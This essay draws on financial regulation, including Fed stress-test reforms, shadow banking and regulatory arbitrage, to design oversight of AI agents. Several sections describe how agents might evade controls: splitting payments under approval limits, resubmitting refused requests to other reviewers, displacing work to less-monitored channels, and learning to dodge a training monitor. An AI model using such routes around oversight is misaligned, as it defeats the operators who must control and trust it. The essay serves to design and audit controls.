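Bank trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for more openness about its stress tests. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) then proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and inviting comments on each year's scenarios and on any material change to the models. On 30 September 2026 the board voted 6 to 1 to finalise the reforms (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it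 will also average each bank's two most recent results (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, has long criticised the old system. The ABA Banking Journal quotes her complaints about "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility", and the lack of any meaningful appeals process. The Federal Reserve argued in its proposal that banks could plan further ahead, and perhaps lend more, if they knew how much capital each line of business would require. Such lending would be a practical example of the good investment that secrecy deters in the model. The bank groups said in a joint statement that public comment would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital more prudently.

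Michael Barr cast the only vote against. He had already set out ten objections to the proposal in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). One is that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, as the bank in Leitner and Williams's model does. Barr also expects banks to use temporary hedges that reduce their losses in the test but would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis. If banks manage their risks mainly with the Federal Reserve's models, they may put less work into their own models and all miss the same danger.

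Barr's objection about public comments applies even to banks that never game the test. Banks will object to the parts of a model that overestimate their losses and ignore the parts that underestimate them. Even if the regulator responds to each comment on its merits, the model may become more lenient every year, which Barr calls a "one-way ratchet".

The proposal also changed the models. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have added about $115 billion to the capital that banks were projected to have left in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic.

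One sign of the slowness that Barr predicted has already appeared. In February 2026 the board kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment (FindKnowDo, *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*). Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that this froze the buffers at "outdated levels". The delay may be a one-off result of changing systems.

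Nobody yet knows how banks will respond to the final rules. Their use of quarter-end dates and their own risk models suggests that Barr is right to expect gaming, but it does not show how much there will be. The theory does not settle the matter either, because openness can do better than secrecy when a regulator, like the Federal Reserve, tests very different banks and has limited freedom to adjust the pass mark for each.

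Some of the banks' complaints can also be addressed without publishing the models. The Federal Reserve expects its reforms to reduce year-to-year changes in capital requirements by about 50%. If one year's result is unrelated to the next, averaging two years' results would halve the typical change without any disclosure. But averaging would not tell a bank how the test will treat a new kind of loan, or let it appeal a mistake.

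Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the pressure group Better Markets, wants supervisors to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test. Supervisors could change it more freely but would need another way to set the buffer.

### What an AI agent needs to know

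Leitner and Williams suggest that their model applies to other cases in which a well-informed but biased person acts for someone who evaluates the action later. One of their examples is a manager who proposes a plan to a board of directors. An AI agent fits this description fairly well. It often knows more about the details of a task than its overseer, and its training may make it more eager to finish than the overseer would like.

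The consequences of failing a test are harder to translate from banks to AI agents. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last may lose nothing by failing, unless its training or instructions make failure matter. If it has nothing to lose, secrecy will not make it more cautious, though it can still make the test a better measure of how the agent normally behaves. The people who build or sell the agent could lose a contract or miss a release date, so secrecy is likely to affect them much as it affects a bank.

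An agent needs to know every rule it is supposed to follow, including which effects need approval, what its limits are and whom to ask when it is unsure. Suppose it handles 1,000 files a day, of which 20 are confidential. If it knows only that some files must stay inside the company, it may ask reviewers about 300 of them. With a clear definition of "confidential", it might ask about only 30, so keeping the definition secret would only waste the reviewers' time.

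When an operator publishes an exact limit, actions can cluster just below it, as with banks that stay just under a size threshold. The operator can publish the rule that payments above $500 need approval without revealing that reviewers check a larger share of payments between $450 and $500. The agent still knows how to comply, and the extra checks may show whether it is splitting purchases to avoid approval.

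Barriers should not depend on secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder, who set out the principle of complete mediation, also argued that a security mechanism should work even if attackers know its design. A gateway that holds the agent's passwords meets this standard, since knowing how the gateway works does not give the agent the passwords. The operator should fix any barrier that would fail once the agent had read its documentation, because an agent with access to the company's files may eventually find that documentation.

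### What can stay private or rotate

An operator can usually keep the exact test tasks, the random choice of actions to check and the scoring details private while still making the rules clear to the agent. Published tasks can end up in a model's training data, and developers can adjust an agent until it does well on them. A description of what the tests look for, such as leaks of customer data, reveals much less, and developers need it to make real improvements.

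Even private tasks become less reliable as developers use them. Suppose a test has 300 tasks and the operator replaces 100 of them every quarter. If an agent passes 95% of the 200 older tasks but only 85% of the 100 new ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The developers may have tuned the agent to the older tasks, or the new tasks may be harder. To find out which, the operator can give both sets to an agent whose developers have never seen any results from them. The operator can publish tasks once they are retired.

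Test results also reveal information. Suppose a team submits 50 versions of an agent for testing on 100 tasks each, and every version would pass 90% of such tasks in the long run. The best of the 50 will typically score about 96% by luck alone. The operator can limit attempts, report the type of problem without naming the task, and use fresh tasks for the final decision. These limits make it harder for the team to fix real faults, so the operator may want to give the team a separate set of practice tasks with full results.

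Barr's ratchet could easily affect an agent's monitor. A team will complain if the monitor keeps blocking its agent's harmless actions, but it has little reason to report harmful actions that the monitor missed. If the operator adjusts the monitor only in response to complaints, the monitor will probably become more lenient. Whenever the operator reviews 20 disputed alarms, it could also review a random sample of actions that the monitor allowed, and consider both before changing anything.

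Secrecy makes it harder for a team to show that a test result is wrong, which was part of Bowman's complaint. A reviewer who did not design the test can hear the team's appeal, look at the private task and tell the team whether the result stands. If the same objection keeps succeeding, the rule the team received was probably unclear, and the operator should rewrite it.

### What outside auditors should see

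A secret test may be a bad one, and the people who run it may have reasons not to admit this. Outside auditors should therefore see the material that is kept from the agent and its developers. Such access proved useful in METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, where examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think less of the company's monitoring.

| Information | Agent and its developers | Outside auditors |
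|---|---|---|
| Rules, limits and how to ask for approval | All of it | All of it |
| What the tests look for | General description | Full detail |
| Current test tasks and scoring | No, apart from practice tasks | Yes |
| Which actions reviewers will check | The overall rate only | How the random choice works, and past choices |
| Results | Type of problem found | Every result, including abandoned tests |
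| Changes to the tests | Any change to the rules | Every change, with its date and reason |

Abandoned tests matter because an operator that runs five tests and reports only the best result can mislead an auditor without falsifying anything. A dated record of changes to the tests lets the auditor check whether the operator made a test easier shortly after an agent failed it.

Auditors need to keep the test tasks they see confidential, for example by reading them on the operator's systems, but they should still be free to publish their overall conclusions. If the operator can veto the report, readers cannot tell whether a criticism is missing because the auditors found no problem or because the operator removed it.

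The auditors should also keep some test tasks secret from the operator. An operator that wants a good audit has much the same incentive as a bank before a stress test, and it may unintentionally tune the agent to its own tasks because it knows them well. The auditors can write 100 tasks of their own from the published rules and compare the agent's scores on these with its scores on the operator's tasks. A much lower score on the auditors' tasks would be a reason to examine how the operator chose its own.

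## Checking whether a control reduced a risk or moved it

An audit can confirm that a control works on its own channel without showing whether it made anyone safer. The control may have caused displacement, meaning that the activity moved to a less controlled channel. If auditors measure only the controlled channel, they will count activity that moved as a success, just as if it had stopped.

### The arithmetic of displacement

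Suppose an operator adds a control to channel A. Incidents on channel B, which agents can use for similar work, then rise.

| Incidents per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Channel B | 5 | 25 | +20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | −10 |

A report on channel A alone would show a 75% fall in incidents, but the total has fallen by only 22% because two thirds of the incidents removed from channel A have moved to channel B. If the control costs $3,000 a month, the operator is paying $300 for each incident it prevents, rather than the $100 calculated from channel A alone.

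Even the total can mislead when the monitor's coverage of A and B differs. If the monitor detects every incident on A but only half of those on B, the control raised the true total from 50 to 60 while the recorded total fell. With these figures, the true total rises whenever the monitor detects fewer than two thirds of the incidents on B.

Incidents on B may also do more damage than those on A. If each incident costs $1,000 on A and $3,000 on B, the monthly cost rises from $55,000 to $85,000, even when the monitor detects every incident.

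### Mortgages outside the banks

A bank that stops making risky loans looks safer even if another lender makes them instead. Seru (2019) argues that any analysis of a banking rule has to examine its effects on both banks and the lenders it doesn't cover.

*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) examines whether regulatory pressure on American banks moved mortgage lending to non-banks, which lend without taking insured deposits. Non-banks roughly doubled their share of new mortgages between 2007 and 2015. Over the same period, banks faced tighter capital rules, lawsuits over past mortgages and, in some cases, a new supervisor. Banks reduced their lending more in counties where they were more exposed to these pressures than in counties where they were less exposed, and non-banks replaced part of the lost lending.

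But non-banks were also getting better at lending, especially those that handled applications online. Buchak and colleagues used a model of the mortgage market to separate the two causes. They attributed about 60% of non-banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. The split is uncertain because it depends on the model. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports figures of up to 55% and 35% from a 2017 draft.

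In either version, counting all the growth outside the banks as displacement would overstate displacement by at least two thirds. The rise in channel B may also have had other causes. If the control caused only 60% of that rise, or 12 incidents, it prevented 18 incidents a month instead of 10.

### Company loans and who bought them

In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) used a confidential register kept by American regulators to track how shares of individual syndicated loans moved between lenders. Syndicated loans are large company loans that several lenders share. For term loans, which the borrower receives in full at the start, the proportion of funding from non-banks rose from about 20% in 1993 to 70% in 2014.

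A bank might sell its share of a loan because the borrower is in trouble rather than because the bank is short of capital. To rule out that explanation, Irani and colleagues compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. Those with lower capital ratios were more likely to sell. The relationship was more than four times as strong for loans that examiners had criticised, which tend to require more capital.

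The register also shows where the loans went. Irani and colleagues matched 5,522 sales between 2002 and 2014 in which an American bank left a term loan and one other lender took over a share of the same size. Other banks bought about a third of these. Collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which buy loans with money raised by selling securities to investors, bought 37%, and mutual funds bought 11%. Insurers and pension funds together bought about 4%.

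Some other weakness can both lower a bank's capital ratio and make it sell loans. The best evidence that capital rules mattered therefore comes from June 2012, when American regulators proposed their version of the Basel III capital rules, which was unexpectedly harsh on mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect borrowers' payments for a fee). Banks with a lot of these rights suddenly faced a capital shortage unrelated to their company loans.

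Over the next quarter, banks with above-median servicing rights were 1.4 percentage points more likely to sell a given loan share, compared with an average chance of 2.5%. Non-banks' share of loans involving such a bank rose by about 0.6 percentage points more than their share of other loans. Irani and colleagues also ran a placebo test that treated the announcement as if it had come a quarter earlier. In that test, banks with larger capital shortfalls were no more likely to sell than others, so the later sales were probably a response to the rule.

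This is convincing evidence that capital rules moved some lending out of banks. But 0.6 points is small compared with a rise from 20% to 70%, so other causes must have contributed, even if the effect built up over several years.

### Private credit

This debate is now about private credit. A Hoover Institution essay defines it broadly as loans that non-banks make and hold, such as a fund's loan to finance the purchase of a mid-sized company. Global News' *The Bank of Canada’s worried about the rise of private credit* (2026) notes that the term has no universal definition, which makes the market harder to measure.

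*The global drivers of private credit* (BIS, 2025) finds that private credit is larger in countries with stricter bank regulation, as we would expect if rules push lending out of banks. But private credit is also larger where interest rates are lower and banks are less efficient. Banks' advantage in raising money cheaply has also narrowed a great deal since 2010, so private credit might have grown even if the rules had not changed.

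*Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024, revised February 2026) finds that private credit funds have a median capital ratio of 36% by bank standards, several times what banks must hold. This is the strongest recent evidence against a simple displacement story, because if the funds had grown by lending with less capital than banks, their capital should be thin.

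Regulation still matters in their account, but through its effect on banks. They argue that a bank would rather lend to a private credit fund than to the companies the fund lends to. According to an earlier summary by Chernenko and colleagues, this is partly because loans to funds have more than enough collateral behind them and so get relatively favourable capital treatment. Banks also prefer to make some loans through affiliated funds, which spares them the supervisory cost of managing a risky loan portfolio.

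The wider research is divided. The review *Private Credit Markets* (2026) cites an estimate that constraints on banks explain two thirds of non-bank lending. It also cites a finding that business development companies, a common type of American private credit fund, have substantial spare capital even in severe stress scenarios.

Some of the risk has returned to the banks. Creditflux's *Regulators fret over hidden risks as tentacles of private credit reach* cites Federal Reserve figures showing that the largest American banks' committed credit lines to these funds grew by 145% in five years, to $95 billion at the end of 2024. That is small relative to a market of more than $3 trillion, but a supervisor who looked only at banks' direct loans to companies would miss it.

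European banks have disclosed €120 billion of private credit exposure, but gaps in their reporting make the figures hard to compare (Walker's *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure* (2026)). The autumn risk update from the EU's three financial supervisors lists private credit among the financial system's key vulnerabilities (EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026)).

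### When displacement is harmless or wanted

Suppose $100 of company loans lose 20% of their value. A bank with $8 of capital against them loses all of it and still has $12 of losses to cover. A fund that bought the loans with $36 of its investors' money and $64 borrowed from a bank still has $16 of its investors' money, and its lender loses nothing. If private credit funds are as well capitalised as Chernenko and colleagues find, moving such loans out of banks may be an improvement, and regulators might even want it.

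It also matters whether the new lender can keep lending in a crisis. Irani and colleagues examined what happened in 2008 to loans that non-banks had partly funded before the crisis. Broker-dealers, hedge funds and other investment funds can lose their own funding quickly. When they had supplied ten percentage points more of a loan, it was about four percentage points more likely to have ended by the close of 2008, compared with an average chance of 66%. A larger share from insurers and pension funds had no such effect.

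The contrast is plausible but is based on little data, because insurers and pension funds held on average only 0.6% of each loan. CLOs, the largest buyers, are in neither group. Irani and colleagues also decline to say whether the growth of non-banks was good or bad overall.

With the commercial paper conduits, the risk had moved only on paper, since the banks' guarantees brought the losses straight back.

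Suppose AI agents use a company's live database as channel A and a disposable copy as channel B. If faulty commands move from A to B, the 20 extra incidents on B do no harm, and the operator should be pleased. The operator may also want agents to send difficult refunds to a person instead of issuing them automatically. Displacement hides a risk without reducing it when the new channel allows the same damage and fewer people watch it. It can also hide a risk that stays with the operator, for example when a contractor's agent takes over the work but still uses the company's accounts.

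### Running the test on agents

Introducing a control on some channels first and comparing them with the rest can give a misleading estimate of its effect, because the control may affect the other channels too. In the original example, the control reduced incidents by 30 on channel A but increased them by 20 on channel B. The comparison would show an improvement of 50, although total incidents fell by only 10.

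The operator can avoid this by also staggering the control across teams. It first records every team's incidents and completed tasks on all channels for several months. It should define incidents by their effects, whatever the channel. It then introduces the control on channel A for a randomly chosen half of the teams. The other teams get the control a few months later, which provides a second test.

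| Incidents per month | Teams with the control | Teams still waiting | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 40 to 10 | 40 to 38 | −28 |
| Channel B | 5 to 25 | 5 to 11 | +14 |
| All channels | 45 to 35 | 45 to 49 | −14 |

Incidents on B would have risen even without the control, just as non-bank mortgage lending would have grown without the new rules. The control therefore displaced 14 of the 28 incidents. The operator could extend the control to B or make the reviewed route faster.

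Total incidents may fall only because the agents are doing less work, so the volume of work needs checking too. Suppose the teams with the control completed 9,000 tasks a month before it was introduced and 7,000 afterwards, with five incidents per 1,000 tasks in both periods. Their incidents would fall from 45 to 35 a month, but their agents would be no safer per task.

The operator should also find out what happened to the other 2,000 tasks. If the company is still paying as many invoices and answering as many customers, somebody is doing that work in a way the figures don't cover. Employees may be doing it by hand again, or using personal AI accounts that the company does not monitor.

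### What can spoil the comparison

Chance is a bigger problem for the total than for the separate channels. If incidents are independent of one another, changes from 5 to 25 a month and from 40 to 10 are both very unlikely to be luck. But the total would rise or fall by 10 or more about a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate stayed the same. After one month, the operator can therefore be fairly sure that incidents have moved, but not that there are fewer of them. To have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 a month, it would need about six months of data from before the control was introduced and six from after. Comparing the two groups of teams takes even more data, because chance affects both groups.

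Counting incidents hardly helps when they are rare. If a serious leak happens once a year on average, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in six months, even if the control is useless. The operator can instead count more frequent warning signs, such as attempts to open restricted files. But a control may reduce the warning signs without affecting serious leaks, so someone should check whether past leaks began with those signs.

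A new model version can change an agent's behaviour more than any control does. If the teams with the control also get the new version first, the operator cannot separate the two effects. The operator should keep the version fixed during the test or upgrade every team on the same day. Introducing the control later in the second group also helps, because an upgrade is unlikely to coincide with both start dates. The result applies only to the version tested. An agent running a newer version may find a different way around the same delay, so the operator should repeat the measurement after a major upgrade.

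The control can also change which incidents the operator counts. A better monitor on channel A will find incidents that the old one missed, so the control may appear to have caused them. To avoid this, the same reviewers should check a random sample from every channel, by the same method, before and after the change.

Teams that know when the control starts may move work off A beforehand, which lowers the baseline on A and makes the control look less effective than it is. The control can also look more effective than it is if a team with the control hands its awkward jobs to a team without it, because the second team's incidents then rise. Choosing teams that rarely share work reduces this second problem.

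Operators can copy two of Irani and colleagues' checks. The first is to pretend that the control started halfway through the baseline period and run the same comparison, which should show no effect. The second is to look at an activity that could not easily have moved. Irani and colleagues used credit lines, which non-banks almost never buy, and found no significant link between a bank's capital and its sales of them. An operator could use a channel that cannot do A's work, such as a tool that only reads the weather. If incidents there also change when the control starts, something else probably changed at the same time.

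## Which lessons from finance carry over to AI agents

Many firms avoid regulatory arbitrage even when it is legal and would save them money. A rule that seemed to work on banks may therefore have worked partly because of other restraints, such as a lawyer's concern for their reputation or a manager's fear of a fine. An overseer who copies the rule for AI agents needs to know whether those restraints will also apply to the agents.

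### Banks that left a loophole unused

Almost all American banks had access to one loophole, a hybrid of debt and equity called trust-preferred securities. A bank's parent company set up a trust, which sold the securities to investors and lent the proceeds to the parent. The parent deducted the interest from its taxable profit. From October 1996, the Federal Reserve also let the parent count the securities as up to about a quarter of its Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind.

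*Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2015) covers 857 of these parent companies between 1996 and 2012, of which 518 issued the securities at some point. The issuers tended to have less spare capital than the rest and a lower franchise value, which is roughly what a bank's business is worth beyond its assets. A bank with loyal depositors and profitable relationships has more to lose by failing, so it usually holds more capital than the rules require and gains little from a loophole.

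The evidence gave less support to two popular explanations for arbitrage. Excluding banks with more than $50 billion in assets did not change the results, so the hope of a government rescue was probably not the main cause. Banks whose managers owned more of the shares also used the securities more, which counts against the view that managers were taking risks with other people's money. The banks compared differ in many ways, but the pattern held when Boyson and colleagues used measures of capital and franchise value from five years earlier.

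The cost of using the loophole also mattered. In 2000 an investment bank began pooling the securities of many small issuers, and small banks quickly joined these pools. The share of parent companies with these securities rose from less than 10% in the early years to about 80% by the end of 2005, partly because mergers removed some of the banks that had none.

An AI agent has no franchise value to protect, and a complicated route around oversight may take it almost no effort. Overseers should therefore expect agents to use more of the loopholes available to them than banks did. Banks that used commercial paper conduits also issued trust-preferred securities, so an overseer who finds an agent using one unreviewed route should check the others.

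### Legal limits and transaction costs

Fleischer identifies five constraints on arbitrage: legal limits, transaction costs, professional norms, ethics and politics. The legal limits include anti-avoidance rules. Fleischer reports that tax rules aimed at a taxpayer's motive are often ineffective, while narrow amendments that close a particular gap are "dull but usually effective".

For an agent, the nearest equivalent to law is the set of permissions that the gateway enforces. These can be stronger than law, because a gateway can block an action instead of punishing it later. Fleischer's point about motive is also encouraging for overseers, who often cannot establish what an agent intended but can usually close a gap without knowing.

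One tax rule worked by adding a transaction cost. In the 1970s and early 1980s, doctors and dentists invested in partnerships that borrowed money to buy businesses such as alpaca farms. The farms produced losses on paper, which the investors used to reduce the tax on their other income. Congress responded by restricting the use of losses from businesses in which the taxpayer took no active part. To avoid the restriction, an investor had to take an active part in the business, and Fleischer points out that ten hours a month at an alpaca farm is a real burden for a busy doctor.

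Transaction costs add to the restraint that the law places on firms. The economist Joseph Stiglitz identified four techniques that would let investors avoid all tax on their investments and wages if capital markets worked perfectly. In practice, many such plans fail because they are complex and carry a risk of being cheated. Start-ups backed by venture capital, for example, usually organise as corporations even though a partnership appears to save tax. One reason is that partnership accounts quickly overwhelm a small business.

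An agent can often deal with that sort of complexity in seconds, which puts it closer than any bank to Stiglitz's imaginary investor. Overseers may have to add friction to the less reviewed route, and it should require something the agent cannot produce by itself, such as a named employee's approval, which is similar to the hours at the alpaca farm. A ten-minute wait does little to deter software, though it gives a reviewer time to act.

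### Professional norms and ethics

Elite law firms earn high fees by advising on deals where the rules are unclear, and clients pay partly for the firms' reputation for sound judgement. Partners watch one another so that nobody damages that reputation with a bad deal. But Fleischer interviewed practising lawyers and found this restraint much weaker than it used to be. One lawyer said that clients "now use 100 different law firms", which lets a client look for the firm with the most convenient opinion.

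An agent has no professional licence to lose, but if it resubmits a refused request and a different reviewer sees it, the agent can end up shopping for opinions. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad request, the chance that at least one of five approves it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The gateway can prevent opinion shopping by detecting repeat requests, sending them back to the first reviewer and showing the earlier refusal to anyone who hears an appeal.

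Fleischer separates professional constraints from ethical ones, meaning a lawyer's personal moral obligations, and considers both "almost trivial" today. Developers try to train something like ethics into their models, such as a willingness to stop when a rule forbids the next step. This could restrain agents better than ethics restrains the legal profession, because every copy of a model gets the same training, whereas a client can usually find a less scrupulous lawyer.

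It is hard to know whether the training worked. METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models more to limited capabilities than to alignment training. An operator should welcome a model that respects the purpose of an exemption, but set the exemption's cap as if the model might not.

### Politics, public approval and bundled rules

A company deals with the same officials for years, so it may give up a lawful scheme to keep their goodwill. An agent has no such relationship with government, though its developer and operator do. Pollman adds a broader restraint, social licence, meaning the approval of the public and others whom a business affects.

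Pollman's main example is the ride-hailing company Uber, which kept its prices low partly by classifying drivers as independent contractors. After a series of scandals in 2017, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing software that the company had used elsewhere to evade enforcement. A court restored the licence in 2018, for a shorter period than usual, after Uber accepted new conditions, including an independent board for its British business. The same year, New York City capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay that raised drivers' earnings by about 23% on average. The minimum pay took away part of what Uber had gained by classifying drivers as contractors.

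Social licence can restrain developers only if the public learns what their agents have done. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, first revealed that OpenAI's agents had posted on a German wiki. If overseers want to rely on public opinion, they need incident reports that don't depend on developers choosing to publish them.

Pollman also argues that arbitrage is harder when rules come in bundles. Facebook had handled the data of 1.5 billion users through Ireland, where corporate taxes were low. Before stricter European privacy law took effect, it moved responsibility for that data to its American headquarters, because it could not keep the Irish arrangement for those users without also accepting the privacy rules.

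An operator can bundle an agent's permissions in the same way. If an agent can switch ten permissions on or off separately, there are 1,024 combinations, and nobody will review them all. The operator could instead offer three fixed packages. One might let the agent read public files with light review, while another adds confidential files and email but sends every outgoing message through a monitor. The agent could not then combine the access of one package with the lighter review of another.

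### How exemptions widen under pressure

Regulators and developers can also widen an exemption themselves. According to Boyson and colleagues, who spoke to regulators, the Federal Reserve accepted trust-preferred securities as capital partly for competitive reasons, since insurance companies could already count them and foreign banks were using similar hybrids. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, did not agree that the securities gave enough support and refused to let the parent companies' subsidiary banks count them.

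Regulators had granted this exemption partly to match competitors, and it proved very hard to withdraw. By early 2010 about $140 billion of the securities were outstanding. Banks that relied more on them had performed worse in the financial crisis and were more likely to need government money. Congress ended the exemption in 2010, but larger banks had three years from January 2013 to phase it out, and regulators later let banks with less than $15 billion in assets keep it permanently.

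Some companies make changing the law part of their business plan, a strategy that Pollman and Jordan Barry call "regulatory entrepreneurship". The scooter company Bird also launched in cities whose laws did not suit it. After setbacks in some cities, it often used its customers' support to lobby for new rules that would let it return.

AI developers can lobby too, but they also write many of the safety rules for their own models. A developer that finds a review too slow may be able to exempt itself without asking a legislature. The temptation is greatest when a competitor has just released a better model or a customer is waiting. OpenAI reported delays from its new security standards, which give some idea of how much time a company could save by loosening such standards.

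Fleischer describes the pressure inside law firms to let deals close. When a tax lawyer raises a problem late in a deal, a colleague may ask, "Are you really telling me that we can't close?" A safety reviewer who objects the day before an AI agent's release faces much the same pressure. The reviewer's pay and promotion should therefore not depend on the people who want the release, and a refusal should stand unless a named executive overrules it in writing.

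Small extensions to an exemption also add up. If the activity it covers grows by 10% each quarter, that activity more than doubles in two years, even though no single extension looks important. A developer's board could ask what share of activity is exempt in total, and compare it with the share when the board first approved the exemptions. Outside auditors should see the same figures.

### What is easier and harder than supervising a bank

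| | Bank supervisor | Overseer of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Reports from the bank and periodic examinations | A log of every action that passes through the gateway |
| Repeating an event | Cannot rerun a crisis | Can restart an agent from a chosen point with one fact changed |
| Changing a rule | Often takes years | Can withdraw a permission within minutes |
| Correcting behaviour | Has to persuade or replace managers | Can retrain the model behind every copy |
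| Time to react | Usually days or longer | Sometimes seconds |
| Variety | Many banks with different owners and businesses | Often many copies of one model |
| Penalties | Fines and lost licences | No proven equivalent for the agent itself |

The advantages are large, but some come with conditions. A complete log is little use if nobody analyses it, and an agent may recognise that a repeated situation is a test. Retraining that fixes one behaviour can change others, so an operator has to test the new version before giving it the old version's permissions.

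The lack of variety among copies of one model may be the most serious disadvantage. Suppose 1,000 different firms each have an independent 1% chance of finding a gap that costs $500 when somebody uses it. About ten will find it, for a total loss of around $5,000. With 1,000 identical copies of one model, there might be a 1% chance that they all find it and a 99% chance that none does. The expected loss is still $5,000, but there is now a 1% chance of losing $500,000. Differences between banks kept 339 of them away from trust-preferred securities, and an operator with a single model has no such protection. Running two unrelated models or capping the total loss would help.

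Fines are also hard to apply to AI agents. A fine works on a bank because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, but an agent owns nothing. Lowering an agent's score in training corrects future versions, but nobody has shown that it deters an agent the way the prospect of a fine deters a firm. Fining the developer or operator is still possible and can make the company improve its controls, which is probably a better aim than trying to deter the agent.

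### When only part of the work earns a reward

Training a model against a monitor may teach it to pass the monitor's checks rather than do what those checks are meant to ensure. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem with employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

In a simple version, an employee divides a fixed number of hours between two equally tiring tasks. If an hour on the first task earns more than an hour on the second, the employee spends every hour on the first. An employer who cannot measure the second task cannot reward it, so any bonus for the first draws effort away from the second.

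Suppose a customer service agent has ten minutes per case. Each minute spent writing the answer is worth $1 to the company. Each of the first two minutes spent checking it is worth $3, and further checking is worth nothing. The agent produces the most value, $14, by writing for eight minutes and checking for two. An agent rewarded only for writing would write for all ten minutes and produce $10, less than the $11 it would produce by splitting its time equally.

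Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus if employees will do some of each task without a bonus. This remedy transfers poorly to reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same whatever it does. Two of their other suggestions transfer better. An employer can give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and an operator can similarly have a separate agent do the checking. An employer can also restrict what else employees may do on the job when good work is hard to measure, and an operator can give an agent fewer permissions when nobody can reliably score its work.

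Operators can also keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result. If the monitor used in training flags far fewer problems afterward but an independent one does not, the model has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the first monitor without becoming much safer.

### A proposal modelled on financial supervision

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of oversight for AI in finance. In the first, software beside each model enforces limits within milliseconds. In the second, the firm combines information from all its models and applies its own policies. Regulators run the third, which uses agents to look for patterns across firms, such as collusion. Independent auditors provide the fourth.

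The third layer addresses the problem that Archegos exposed: each firm may see only activity that is harmless by itself but dangerous when combined with activity at other firms. Kurshan and colleagues would have firms send anonymised data to the regulator's agents. They would also give an AI system less autonomy in riskier settings, for example by requiring human approval when it deals with clients.

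The case study concerns spoofing, in which traders mislead others by placing orders they intend to cancel. In it, the layered controls isolate the behaviour in real time. This makes the design plausible, but it is weaker evidence than years of use across real firms would be.

The benefit of several layers depends on how independent they are. If each of four layers misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% get past all four. If all four use the same model and make the same mistakes, 10% get through. Kurshan and colleagues recommend decentralised and varied components partly because financial firms rely on so few AI suppliers. A regulator that adopted the design would need to check which model each layer uses, since four products with different names may all depend on a single supplier.

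### Is finance a poor guide?

A critic could object that AI agents don't resemble banks closely enough for the comparison to hold. A bank consistently seeks profit, which helps regulators predict what it will do. An agent may behave differently after a new instruction or a model update, so it may have no stable interest that would help an overseer predict its behavior. The explanation of why some banks avoided trust-preferred securities also depends on what those banks stood to lose, and it is unclear whether an agent has anything to lose.

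Banks also have legal rights to comment on proposed rules, appeal decisions and sue their regulators, as bank trade groups did over the stress tests. Many financial rules are compromises with those rights and with the cost of collecting data. An overseer of AI agents who can read every action and withdraw any permission might copy these compromises needlessly. Quarterly reporting, for example, makes little sense when a complete log already exists.

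The opposing view is that the switching condition depends only on routes and costs. An agent with no interests can meet it merely by retrying after refusals, so a gap in the rules matters regardless of the agent's interests.

The critic is largely right about deterrence. Financial rules that work because people fear a fine or a damaged reputation give little guidance on controlling an agent directly. The objection is much weaker against rules that define actions by their effects, add up activity across channels or set a backstop, provided software enforces them. For example, a prepaid card limits an agent's spending whether or not the agent has stable interests. The companies that build and operate agents do have stable interests, lawyers and legal rights, so evidence from finance about lobbying and fines applies to them fairly directly.
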